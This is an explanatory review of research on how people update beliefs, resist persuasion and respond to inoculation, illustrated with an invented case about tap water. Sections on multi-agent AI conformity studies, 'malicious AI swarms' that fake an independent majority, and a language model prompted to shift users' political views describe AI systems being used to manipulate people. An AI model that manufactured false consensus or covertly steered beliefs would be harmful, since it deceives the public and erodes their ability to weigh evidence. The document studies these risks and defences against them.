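LR = (c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.6¹⁰) / (c × 0.4 + (1 − c) × 0.4¹⁰)

| Chance of a shared origin (c) | LR of ten endorsements | Dana's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.69 |

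A one-in-ten suspicion is enough to make ten voices worth little more than one. The reason is that ten weak sources working separately would hardly ever agree completely, so their unanimity is itself a sign that they are copying. Eight endorsements and two objections would be better evidence. In this simple model a split rules out a single origin, and the ratio is 1.5⁸ / 1.5² = 1.5⁶, or about 11. (With highly reliable sources, unanimity is less surprising and the suspicion does less damage.)

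People who count how many others hold an opinion, without asking where those opinions came from, will be far too confident in it. Software makes this mistake more likely because one operator can use a single model to produce any number of speakers.

### Several machines and one person

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether the number of AI agents speaking matters when the arguments stay the same. Participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five conversational agents, and knew they were talking to AI. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. A single agent presented all the prepared arguments, while a group divided them among its members.

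When the agents disagreed with them, people facing three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents on a six-point scale, while people facing one moved 0.16 points away. That difference equals about 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Five agents did not shift people's opinions reliably more than one did. In Asch's experiments, too, majorities of more than three had little additional influence. Participants reported more pressure to agree when there were more agents, and one compared the group to a high-school clique. They did not report treating a larger group's views as better evidence, which is reasonable if they assumed that all the agents ran on the same system.

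However, each group had only about 30 people, so a modest informational effect could have gone unnoticed. The advantage of three agents over one also appeared on only one of the two topics. Participants gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversation, so the change was more than politeness in the chat, but nobody followed up with them later.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people each talk with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed and two supported the participant. In a third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other. On factual questions, unanimous opposition produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion, and a lone opponent produced the smallest. Gradual conversion raised people's confidence late in the conversation. On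 questions of value, the differences between conditions were smaller and less consistent.

The larger effect on factual questions suggests that people were treating agreement as evidence, which seems at odds with what Song's participants reported. The two studies may not conflict, since people can be poor judges of what influenced them. But three opponents also make more opposing arguments than one does, so Lee and Lee's comparison can't separate the effect of the number of voices from the effect of the balance of arguments. The clearest differences were in how far opinions moved in either direction, and there was no group without agents to show how much they would have shifted anyway.

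Asking people to give money is a tougher test of social influence than asking them for ratings. In a pilot reported in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), five agents urged each of 29 people to give part of their payment to a children's charity. Average gifts rose from $0.23 to $1.04 when the agents' profiles resembled the participant in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, and from $0.16 to $0.38 when they did not. One participant in the first group explained feeling obliged to give because others were giving, although the others were agents with no money to give. The pilot is tiny and has no condition without agents, so it can't separate group pressure from the effect of simply being asked.

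Studies of whether people conform to physical robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites three robot versions of Asch's experiment. One found no significant conformity, another found significant conformity, and in the third, children conformed while adults tended to resist.

AI agents can also change what a group of people agrees on. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had mixed groups of people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds, in randomly matched pairs. When a third of the members were AI agents, the agents supplied 61 per cent of the words in the final shared description. People at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, then gradually adopted it as it became common. However, a convention for describing a shape is very different from a belief about drinking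 water, and the aim of the game was to adopt a partner's words.

### Swarms: what is forecast and what is known

All these experiments used small groups of agents and short conversations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is about manipulation on a much larger scale. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. The paper warns that such a swarm could plant the same opinion in many communities at once and make it look like the independent view of a majority. Readers would then overestimate how much evidence that majority provides, as Dana would if she multiplied ten ratios that came from one post. Some readers would also repeat the opinion themselves, which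 would add real people to the apparent majority.

The argument is a plausible forecast, and research on human groups gives some support to each step. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and on whether people turn to sources they can verify. The main measurement they cite from an earlier operation is reassuring. During the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human labour limited that campaign in ways that would not limit software.

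In October 2026, some of the same researchers wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect people working with AI tools to be the more immediate concern. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility among readers in a survey experiment. These findings don't show whether the extra articles changed anyone's beliefs.

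The laboratory results do not fill this gap. Song's participants knew that the agents were machines, so they had good reason to discount the agreement. A swarm would hide this, so its apparent consensus might have the informational influence that the agents in the experiment seemed to lack. But the participants were also paid to spend more than twenty minutes in conversation, while someone scrolling through a feed may give each post a second or two and ignore most of them.

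## The anticipated costs of changing one's mind

Giving up a belief can have bad consequences besides pressure from a group. Suppose Dana has spent two years campaigning against the water company. If she decides that the water is safe, the other campaigners may drop her, and she will have to admit that she frightened her neighbours for nothing. Expecting these consequences can affect what she says in public, but psychologists and economists disagree about whether it can affect what she believes.

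### What a belief is worth

Sharot, Rollwage and colleagues (2022), in *Why and When Beliefs Change*, propose that a belief has a utility, which comes from the outcomes of holding it. Some outcomes are external, such as money or friends, and others are internal, such as relief or pride. Only some of them depend on whether the belief is true. If Dana came to believe that the water is safe, the outcomes might be these:

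| | Depends on whether the water is safe | Does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| External | She stops buying bottled water and stays healthy | The other campaigners drop her |
| Internal | She has the satisfaction of being proved right | She stops worrying |

On this account, a person changes her mind when the new belief is worth more to her than the old one. Suppose Dana believes that the water is unsafe, and that changing her mind would, in invented numbers, gain her 4 points from being more likely to be right and 1 from relief, but lose her 7 in standing among her friends. The sum is 4 + 1 − 7 = −2, so she keeps her belief. If her friends change their minds, the loss of standing may shrink to 2. The sum is then 4 + 1 − 2 = +3, so she changes hers, even if she thinks her friends know nothing about water. Sharot and colleagues think people are at least partly unaware of making this comparison,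 according to Wright's essay *The Good and Bad News About Beliefs*, which quotes the paper at length.

If they are right, a correction should work better when it doesn't threaten people's friendships or their picture of themselves. Sharot and colleagues recommend "surprising validators", people the audience trusts but doesn't expect to hold the new view, such as a conservative politician who supports gay rights. A fellow campaigner who announced that the water was safe would show Dana that people can say so and still belong. But the campaigner would also be speaking against her own interest, like the filter salesman who praises the tap water, which makes her word better evidence. So the success of surprising validators doesn't show that social costs affect belief.

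### How much evidence would it take?

The sum doesn't specify how the costs combine with the evidence. *Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) offers a formal model in which a person unconsciously works out how likely each claim is, and then unconsciously chooses the one that is worth more to believe. The title refers to Blaise Pascal, who advised people to believe in God because of what they stand to gain if God exists. Rigoli suggests that people already form their beliefs in much this way.

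Let p be the probability that the evidence alone would give to the water being safe, and let being right be worth 10 points to Dana and being wrong nothing. Believing that the water is safe then has an expected accuracy value of 10p, and believing that it is unsafe has one of 10(1 − p). At p = 0.7 these are 7 and 3, and the difference is the 4 points in the sum above. With the relief and the lost standing included, she switches when

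10(2p − 1) + 1 − 7 > 0,

which means when p is above 0.80. Other values give other thresholds.

| Value of being right | Lost standing | Probability needed before Dana switches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 7 | No evidence is enough |

In this model, evidence still influences what a person believes, except when they have little to gain from being right. That may be true of many political questions. Dana will suffer if she is wrong about her own water. Being wrong about the national crime rate will do her almost no harm, but holding an opinion her friends think is wrong could do her a lot.

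Rigoli's model weighs the value of believing the water is safe, not the value of its being safe. Dana would benefit from clean water whatever she believed, so that benefit appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The model therefore does not predict that people generally believe what they would like to be true.

Rigoli defines confidence as the difference in value between the two beliefs, which leads to an odd prediction. If the campaigners became twice as unforgiving, Dana would become more certain that the water was unsafe, even though she had learned nothing new about it and her unconscious estimate was still 0.7 in favour of its being safe. This would be hard to check because neither stage of the process can be observed.

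### Can anyone believe at will?

Joseph Sommer, Julien Musolino and Pernille Hemmer reject the idea that desire directly affects what people believe. A poster summarising their theory includes the instruction "try to believe you've won the lottery". The belief would be delightful, but nobody can adopt it. In an interview for Lally (2023), *Study examines what drives belief*, Sommer gives the example of someone who has planned a picnic. However much she wants sunshine, once she sees the rain, he says, "you cannot continue to believe it is not raining".

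Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer (2023), in *Updating, Evidence Evaluation, and Operators*, separate updating from evidence evaluation. Updating is the step from evidence to belief, and they hold that wishes cannot touch it. Evaluation covers searching for evidence, deciding whether to accept it, recalling what one knows, reasoning about it, and settling which hypotheses to consider. Wishes can influence all of these. Dana cannot simply decide that the laboratory report is wrong. But she can leave it unread, or spend an evening finding out who paid for it and remembering every earlier test that went badly. By the time she finishes, she may have so little evidence left that an honest calculation keeps her where she was. (These manoeuvres belong with the other defences people use against persuasion.)

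Good evidence shows that people avoid unwelcome information. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) note in *Mindful Economics* that many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse to be tested for it, even though the test is free, accurate and available anonymously. Both theories can explain this.

The lottery example is less damaging to the utility account than it looks, because someone who believed she had won would start spending money she did not have and would face overwhelming evidence that she was wrong. Rigoli considers a person who would receive a billion dollars for believing that Vladimir Putin is president of the United States. To avoid concluding that she would believe it, he assumes that the value of any payoff levels off at some maximum, so that a very improbable claim stays unbelievable however large the payoff. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute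 because nobody knows where the maximum lies. *Wishful Thinking*, an economics paper, makes the general point that a theory of chosen beliefs has no content unless it specifies what constrains the choice. Molnar and Loewenstein, in *Thoughts and Players*, add an evolutionary reason to expect constraints. If people could feel admired just by deciding that they were, they would have no need to do anything admirable.

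Still, Molnar and Loewenstein disagree with Sommer about how tight the constraints are. They think people with a powerful motive, such as the severely ill, sometimes seem able to ignore virtually all the evidence and believe what they want. Sommer could reply that such patients are explaining the evidence away, which an observer could not easily tell from ignoring it.

An experiment might distinguish the two accounts. If wishes affect beliefs only through searching and arguing, their effect should disappear when people can do neither. The utility account also implies that people should become less biased when the reward for being right is larger, even if they can learn nothing further. Another test would be to change the social cost while the evidence stays the same. Suppose the campaigners make peace with the company because it has paid for a playground, and Dana knows this. On the utility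 account, her belief about the water should start to shift straight away, whereas on Sommer's it should shift only if she goes back to the evidence she had dismissed.

### Shocks, losses and coloured dots

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran something close to the first two tests. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered. The experimenters kept switching which tilt was dangerous, so a habit of answering "left" could not affect the result.

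Someone who wants to believe that no shock is coming will mistake a dangerous pattern for a safe one more often than the reverse, so the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pattern measures wishful thinking. Three more experiments, with 1,054 people online, replaced the shock with a loss of money.

Engelmann and colleagues derived their predictions from a model in which people trade comfort against accuracy. The distance between the belief a person adopts and the belief the evidence supports is

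distortion = aqZ / (M + 2λ)

where a is how much anticipation troubles her, q is the chance of the shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock is, M is the bonus for accuracy, and λ is the mental cost of fooling herself, which is higher when the pattern is clear. If aqZ is 1, M is 2 and λ is 4, the distortion is 1 / 10 = 0.10. Raising the bonus to 12 halves it.

People identified dangerous patterns less accurately in all four experiments, and the bias was greater when the patterns were harder to make out. In the first three experiments, making the bonus 20 to 200 times larger did not reduce the bias. With the larger bonus, people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but they were no more accurate. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but had no statistically significant effect on wishful thinking.

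The fourth experiment used a task in which effort helps. Participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, and could count them. A larger bonus did reduce wishful thinking, specifically among the people who worked harder and became more accurate.

The results raise problems for both theories. The bias appeared even when people saw the pattern too briefly to search for evidence or construct an argument, which Sommer and colleagues' theory does not easily explain. They could reply that desire directs attention, and that attention is a kind of search. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot suggest this in *The value of beliefs* for a similar experiment, in which people looked at a blend of a face and a house and more often saw a face when they had a financial reason to. But if search can happen within 0.15 seconds, it is hard to say what would count as a wish affecting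 updating directly.

The utility account has trouble explaining the results for the bonus and the size of the loss. A very large λ could explain why the bonus had no effect, since M would hardly matter in comparison. But it could not explain the result for the loss, because in the formula the distortion grows in proportion to Z whatever the value of λ. People do seem to shade their beliefs towards comfort, but these experiments give little sign that they adjust the amount to what it costs them or how much comfort it brings.

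A fifth experiment, with 600 people, described the same kind of outcome as either a loss or a gain. People again showed wishful thinking about losses, but were, if anything, pessimistic about gains. Dread of a loss may therefore motivate wishful thinking more than hope for a gain does.

### Paying for accuracy

Other studies of payment mostly agree with those first three experiments. Engelmann and colleagues cite one in which bonuses of up to $50 failed to correct football fans' excessive expectations of their own team, and another in which incentives did not change people's optimism about bad events in their own lives. However, a 2020 study found that payment can reduce self-serving memory errors. People can try harder to remember, but fans predicting Sunday's score have nothing more to look up.

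Payment can also change people's answers without changing their beliefs. When a survey asks whether unemployment rose under a president from the other party, some people may say yes just to express their opinion of him. If paying a dollar for the correct answer brings the two parties' answers closer together, part of the gap was never a difference in belief. The Swiss students who gave up a wrong answer about lines when offered a franc were probably doing something similar. Researchers therefore can't assume that payment reduced motivated reasoning just because it reduced a bias.

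### Motivated reasoning in politics

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Ziva Kunda reviewed the research on it in 1990, and Molnar and Loewenstein credit that work with identifying the strategies people use to reach beliefs that make them feel good. When the desired conclusion marks a person as a member of her group, psychologists call the reasoning identity-protective. Dana's view of the water company might have become a belief of this kind.

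Motivated reasoning is hard to detect because a perfectly rational person can also lose trust in a source that contradicts them, as Dana's brother did with the laboratory. An observer who knew that he also hated the water company might have accused him of it.

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem by asking people for the median of their beliefs about a political fact, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them their number was too high or too low, and they judged whether the source was truthful.

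Suppose a source either always tells the truth or always lies. Dana thinks the true level of some pollutant is equally likely to be above or below 6 units, and the source says it is above. A truthful source would say this if the level is above 6, and a lying one would say it if the level is below 6. Dana gives each case a probability of 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing about the source's honesty from the message. The same would be true if the source said the level was below 6. If she trusts the source more when its message suits her campaign, her prior belief about the level can't explain why.

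Thaler found that people placed more trust in politically welcome messages about immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. The design depends on people giving their real median. If Dana says 6 but privately thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the level is higher, she has good reason to trust the source that says "higher". Even so, this is much better evidence than a correlation between people's party and their beliefs. It doesn't decide between Sharot and Sommer, because both allow wishes to affect how people evaluate evidence, which includes judging a source.

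Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Dan Kahan and colleagues suggesting that education can make people more prone to self-serving errors. People who did best on tests of numeracy and reflective thinking were more prone to these errors on subjects such as gun control and climate change, though less prone to them on politically neutral questions.

A made-up example shows how skill could have this effect. Thirty of 90 families who drink tap water have a rash, as do 15 of 30 families who drink bottled water. The raw counts make tap water look worse, but the rates are 33 per cent for tap water and 50 per cent for bottled. A campaigner against tap water who is good with numbers may accept the raw counts because they support her view, and would work out the rates only if the counts had gone the other way. Someone who never thinks to work out rates would make the same mistake whichever side it helped.

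A later attempt to replicate Kahan's "motivated numeracy" result failed, so that result can't support a general claim that clever people are more biased. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that higher cognitive ability improved people's judgements of news overall, including judgements that went against their own positions. On some topics, though, people with higher ability showed more motivated reasoning, and more complex topics produced more motivated reasoning in general. If the effect of ability varies by topic, we would expect studies of different topics to disagree.

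Another explanation involves no motive. People who read more about politics have more stored beliefs with which to judge a new claim. Sommer and colleagues argue that much apparent irrationality may come from prior knowledge, and that researchers often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether it came from that knowledge or from faulty reasoning. Bénabou and Tirole treat anger at a piece of evidence as a sign that someone is protecting a belief, because a person who merely reasons badly has no cause to resent more information. The sign is imperfect, since people also get angry when they think someone is lying to them.

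### Disliking the remedy

People sometimes resist a belief because they dislike what would have to be done if it were true. If the pipes in Dana's town are corroding, the council may have to raise taxes, and a resident who hates the tax may decide that the pipes are fine. Psychologists call this solution aversion. Rigoli gives the example of the head of an oil company who would have to give up profitable business if she accepted that the climate was changing.

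In *How people update beliefs about climate change*, Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues studied people who were unsure that humans are changing the climate and who did not favour an international agreement to cut emissions. These people changed their beliefs when told that temperatures would probably rise less than they had thought, but not when told that temperatures would probably rise more. Solution aversion could explain this, because accepting the second message would strengthen the case for an agreement they did not favour. But they also doubted the science to begin with, so they may simply have found the bad news less credible.

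An experimenter would isolate the effect of the proposed solution by giving everyone the same evidence of a problem and varying only the solution. Half of Dana's neighbours would read that a tax must fund new pipes, and half that the company must. The source would also have to be equally disinterested in both versions. If the person who reports the corrosion also wants the tax, residents have a legitimate reason to wonder whether he is exaggerating.

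### Good news and bad news

Sharot's earlier research suggested that people learn more from good news than from bad. In the usual experiment, participants estimate their own risk of events such as cancer or burglary, see the actual average risk, and estimate again. Those who had overestimated their risk lowered their estimates substantially, while those who had underestimated it raised theirs much less. *The Automatic Nature of Motivated Belief Updating* (2018) describes a 2016 study that found a similar bias among American voters, who revised their election forecasts more readily after hearing that their own candidate was ahead in the polls. It argues that the bias is automatic and does not come from effortful reasoning. If so, that would favour the utility account over Sommer's.

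Critics say that ordinary Bayesian updating can produce the same results. Suppose Dana thinks that the average person's risk of burglary is 40 per cent, but that her dog halves the odds in her case, so her own risk is 25 per cent. She then learns that the average is really 30 per cent. Burglary is rarer than she thought, so she correctly lowers her own estimate to 18 per cent. But the researcher records the news as bad, because 30 is more than 25, and concludes that she ignored a warning. This error can arise with anyone who has sound reasons to think they are safer than average, and it makes people look less responsive to bad news than they are.

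In 2022 Burton and colleagues published a further critique. Garrett and Sharot replied in 2023 and reported that they could not replicate a bias for neutral events. If the bias did appear for events that are neither good nor bad, desire could not be its cause.

Experiments that measure how likely people think each possible outcome is are less prone to the burglary problem. In one type described by Bénabou and Tirole, people estimate their chances of falling in each tenth of the group for intelligence or looks. They then learn whether they rank above or below another participant, and the researcher calculates how much their estimates should change. The early studies found that people responded to good news about as much as they should, and too little to bad news. Engelmann and colleagues report that follow-up work has given mixed results, and that a 2021 study of beliefs about winning money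 found no such asymmetry.

The average may also hide differences between people. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, estimated several biases at once in a laboratory experiment and found some optimists and some pessimists, so one sample could easily be optimistic on average and another pessimistic. Circumstances may matter too, since Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating beliefs under perceived threat*, found that the preference for good news disappeared when people felt threatened.

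People also differ in what they count as good news. In the climate study, people already convinced that humans are changing the climate changed their beliefs more when they heard that temperatures would rise further than expected. Wright speculates that they enjoyed feeling vindicated. Dana might likewise accept a bad test result more quickly than a good one, since it would show that her two years of campaigning were worthwhile. But unless a researcher establishes beforehand which belief a person would rather hold, the utility account can explain a shift in any direction.

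### When nothing can be done

Belief may also depend on whether a person could do anything about the danger. Suppose the evidence gives a 0.3 probability that the water is unsafe, and believing it is unsafe would cause Dana 2 points of worry. If she can afford bottled water, ignoring a real danger would cause her 8 points of avoidable illness. The expected loss from ignoring it is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, which is more than the 2 points of worry, so she is better off taking the danger seriously. If she has no other water, she will be just as ill whatever she believes, so ignoring the danger does no extra harm and she may as well not worry.

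Rigoli cites a 2009 experiment that tested this idea with a story about an orchard. Some of the apples were deadly, and a child who often walked there picked and ate some despite his father's orders. Participants estimated the probability that the child had picked a deadly one. In one version the father could do nothing to stop the child, and in the other he could put up a fence after hearing the participant's estimate. Participants gave a higher probability when the fence was possible, although a fence would not change how many apples were deadly.

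Rigoli considers effects of this kind perhaps the most compelling evidence that motives influence belief. But participants in the fence version were in effect advising the father, so they may have stated a higher probability than they believed in order to get the fence built. Having participants bet on the outcome without the father's knowledge would help to rule this out.

The same reasoning applies to fear appeals, messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them. On the utility account, people should be more likely to believe a leaflet about arsenic if it also tells them where to collect clean water for free. An increase in the number of people collecting water would not be enough to show this, because people who already believed in the danger would also use the new supply. Researchers would have to measure belief in the danger separately from water collection, and compare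 people who were told about the supply with people who were not.

The experiments on threat have also had mixed results. Engelmann's participants could not prevent the shocks and tended to miss the signs of them, but there was no comparison group that could prevent them. In the experiments by Garrett and colleagues, however, feeling threatened made people more responsive to bad news. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot suggest that this is adaptive, because underestimating a risk does more harm in dangerous surroundings. Being more responsive helps only if people can take precautions, so the obvious next experiment is to threaten two groups equally and give only one of them a way to prevent the harm.

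## How people resist persuasion

If Dana wants to keep believing the tap water is unsafe, she can defend that belief before she reads the laboratory's report, while she reads it, or even after she accepts its findings. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) reviews research on the defences people use at each stage.

### The defences, from first to last

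People can resist a message by avoiding it, which takes almost no effort and spares them from having to answer it. Shoppers cross the street to get away from a salesperson, and web users avoid looking at banner advertisements. In one experiment that Fransen and colleagues describe, smokers paid more attention to a message that smoking does no harm than to one that it is dangerous, and non-smokers did the opposite. However, people can't tell which messages are sound without reading them, so those who avoid them miss good evidence along with bad. They also get no practice at answering objections, which leaves them badly prepared when someone raises one in person.

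Once Dana has seen the report, her easiest defence is to dismiss the laboratory. She needs only one fact about it, such as who paid for the test, whereas to rebut the report she would have to follow the chemistry. Dismissing a laboratory can be justified, for example when it would call the water safe whatever it found. But people also apply general rules such as "all advertising is untruthful", which lead them to reject honest advertisements too. Dismissing the source fails when a second, unconnected laboratory gets the same result, or when Dana can check the figures herself.

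Counterarguing takes more effort. She has to compare the report with what she knows, notice where they conflict and think of an objection. She may fail because the arguments are strong, she is distracted, or she knows too little. She may also not realise that anyone is trying to persuade her. People argue less with stories than with open appeals, apparently because the intent to persuade is less obvious, and may start arguing again when something in the story reveals it.

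Someone who can't find an objection to a report can still resist it by thinking of reasons for her own view, which psychologists call bolstering, or of friends who share it. Either can work even if she doesn't understand the report, but neither refutes it. Bolstering doesn't help if the report disproves the reason she was relying on, and it can make a mistake harder to correct. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, finds that corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the misinformation.

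People can also accept a message but limit its effect on their overall judgement. When they heard about President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, strongly committed supporters gave less weight to a politician's honesty and morality, and more to intelligence and leadership. They did this most when the news was hard to refute. Suppose a supporter rated Clinton +3 for leadership and +1 for honesty, and the affair lowers her honesty rating to −3. If the two count equally, her overall judgement falls from 2 to 0. If she now gives leadership a weight of 0.8 and honesty 0.2, her overall judgement is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.8. It has hardly changed, although she believes all of the news. The new weights become a problem when she judges a dishonest opponent who leads well, because she must either excuse his dishonesty too or go back to her old weights.

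### What makes an attitude strong

A strong attitude lasts, resists attack and affects what a person does. Its strength depends partly on how sure she is of it (certainty), how much she cares about it (importance) and how much she knows about the subject (knowledge). These don't always go together. Dana, for example, cares intensely about the water but knows little chemistry.

Someone who has seen more evidence can be harder to persuade than someone who gives the same probability based on less. Suppose Dana has seen 5 tests of the water, 3 of them clean, and an engineer has seen 100, 60 of them clean. If both go by the share of clean tests, each gives a probability of 0.6 that the next one will be clean. If they then see five more tests, none of them clean, Dana's estimate falls to 3 / 10 = 0.30, but the engineer's falls only to 60 / 105 = 0.57. The engineer's greater resistance is justified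 because five results add little to the 100 already seen.

People think harder about a message when the issue matters to them, as the students who might have to sit the exam did, but only if they read or hear it. According to Fransen and colleagues, people with stronger opinions are more likely to avoid persuasive messages.

Even a belief that someone holds with great certainty can be weakened by argument if they have no knowledge to back it up. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, studied health beliefs that students accepted without question, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Students rated these beliefs an average of 12.44 on a 15-point scale, but those who had read about 600 words of opposing arguments rated them 9.94. The difference is equivalent to about 18 points on a scale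 from 0 to 100, more than twice the effect of the newspaper opinion pieces that Coppock and colleagues tested on political issues. McGuire's messages could use invented facts, which made them more persuasive, but the students had also never had to defend these beliefs.

### Reactance

People sometimes resist a message mainly because it tells them what to think. Reactance is the anger and counterarguing that arise when people feel their freedom to decide is threatened. If a leaflet orders Dana to drink the tap water, she may refuse partly because it is an order. People can react this way to advice that is in their interest, or even to a message they already agreed with. Occasionally they do more of what the message told them not to do, which researchers call a boomerang effect.

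Researchers measure reactance by asking people how angry a message made them and counting the negative thoughts they list after reading it. In the account that Fransen and colleagues favour, these two components, anger and counterarguing, are intertwined, so neither alone is enough to describe the reaction. A meta-analysis of 20 studies supported this account. Better answers to Dana's objections may therefore not win her over, because she can still be angry at the order. But the meta-analysis doesn't show how often ordinary messages provoke reactance.

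Some people are more prone to reactance than others. Researchers often measure this with a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". Several studies have found more reactance in younger people than in older people.

### Forewarning

A warning can tell people the topic of a coming message, or it can tell them that someone intends to persuade them. A warning about the topic gives people time to prepare. If Dana learns on Monday that a speaker will defend the water on Thursday, she has three days to think of objections, and warnings do work better when more time passes before the message. A warning about intent gives her a reason to doubt the speaker, and perhaps to feel pushed, so it could work immediately, even on a subject she knows nothing about.

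*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning about persuasive intent in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 other political questions with Grok 4.5, and the model tried to change their views. Before the conversation, some participants read a short text explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by about 48 per cent but did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general.

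In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this had no detectable additional effect. Attitude change fell by 3.5 points with the extra information and by 3.2 points without it, though both estimates had margins of error of more than 3 points.

The figure of 48 per cent is uncertain. On a 100-point scale, the pooled reduction was about 2 points, while people who saw no warning shifted by an average of 8.4, which would make the reduction closer to a quarter. However, the averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise. Part of that shift may also not have been persuasion, because the models argued against almost everyone's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time anyway. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the figures suggest. Orchinik and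 Rand assigned people to the warned and unwarned groups at random, so the comparison between them is sound, but the study is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review.

They also did not test whether the warning made people resist a model that was trying to correct a false belief. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites a 2020 study in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

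### Inoculation

Warning people means telling them to expect an attack on their beliefs. Inoculating them also involves showing them a weakened form of the attack, with a rebuttal. McGuire compared people who hold unquestioned beliefs to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until the first infection. They seldom hear objections, so they are confident in their beliefs but unprepared to defend them.

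In the original experiment, published in 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis used four such beliefs. Students received arguments against some of the beliefs along with refutations, only supporting arguments for others, and nothing about the rest. A strong attack followed a few days later. The students' beliefs weakened least where they had already seen objections refuted.

McGuire's follow-up with 168 students, published the same year, tested whether inoculation also works against arguments that nobody has refuted. He told the students they were trying out a test of analytic ability and had them read and underline the messages in a single session. These are their average beliefs after the attack, compared with 12.44 for students who read nothing.

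| What students read before the attack | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refuting the same arguments that the attack used prevented 89% of the damage, (12.16 − 9.94) / (12.44 − 9.94) = 0.89. Refutation prevented almost none of the damage from new arguments unless the students had also read arguments in favour of the belief. McGuire's explanation was that people find arguments for something obvious boring until they read an objection and realise they might need those arguments.

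Other early experiments found some protection against new arguments. When John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the research in 2010, inoculation worked about as well against new arguments as against the refuted ones. They had to leave out McGuire's own experiments because the published reports lacked the necessary statistics. McGuire's results may have differed because his students read everything in one sitting and had little time to think of further support. Banas and Rains also found that the protection began to fade after two weeks. Raising the threat did not reliably increase resistance, which is a problem for the theory because threat is supposed to motivate people to build their defences.

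Rains later replicated the original experiment with Fransen, Mollen and colleagues. Their paper, *Sixty Years Later* (2023), analysed data from 679 students at Dutch universities, who read essays about antibiotics and investment in education and then faced an attack two to seven days later. The inoculated students resisted the attack better than those who had read supporting arguments or nothing.

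The design may have made inoculation look more effective than it was. Following the original procedure, the team did not measure beliefs until the students had read the essays, and then excluded 188 people who scored below 10 out of 15 on either belief. If the objections had already weakened some students' beliefs, the inoculated group would have lost its most persuadable members before the attack began. This is plausible because, in McGuire's own figures, belief without any attack averaged 11.30 after refuted objections alone and 13.48 after supporting arguments alone.

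### Short videos and long feeds

Modern inoculation often targets a manipulation technique, so that one lesson can apply to new falsehoods. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. Each video warns viewers about manipulation, explains the technique and shows a harmless, funny example. In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's recognition of the techniques in invented posts by 0.28 to 0.68 SD, but improved their judgements of which posts to trust by only 0.10 to 0.32 SD.

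The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, the team asked some viewers, and a comparison group who had not seen a video, to name the technique in a headline. Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than the comparison group by an effect size of 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. If half of the comparison group answered correctly, that would be a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The gain was small, though the advertisement was cheap. Because the question told viewers to look for a technique, the result doesn't show whether they would notice one without being asked.

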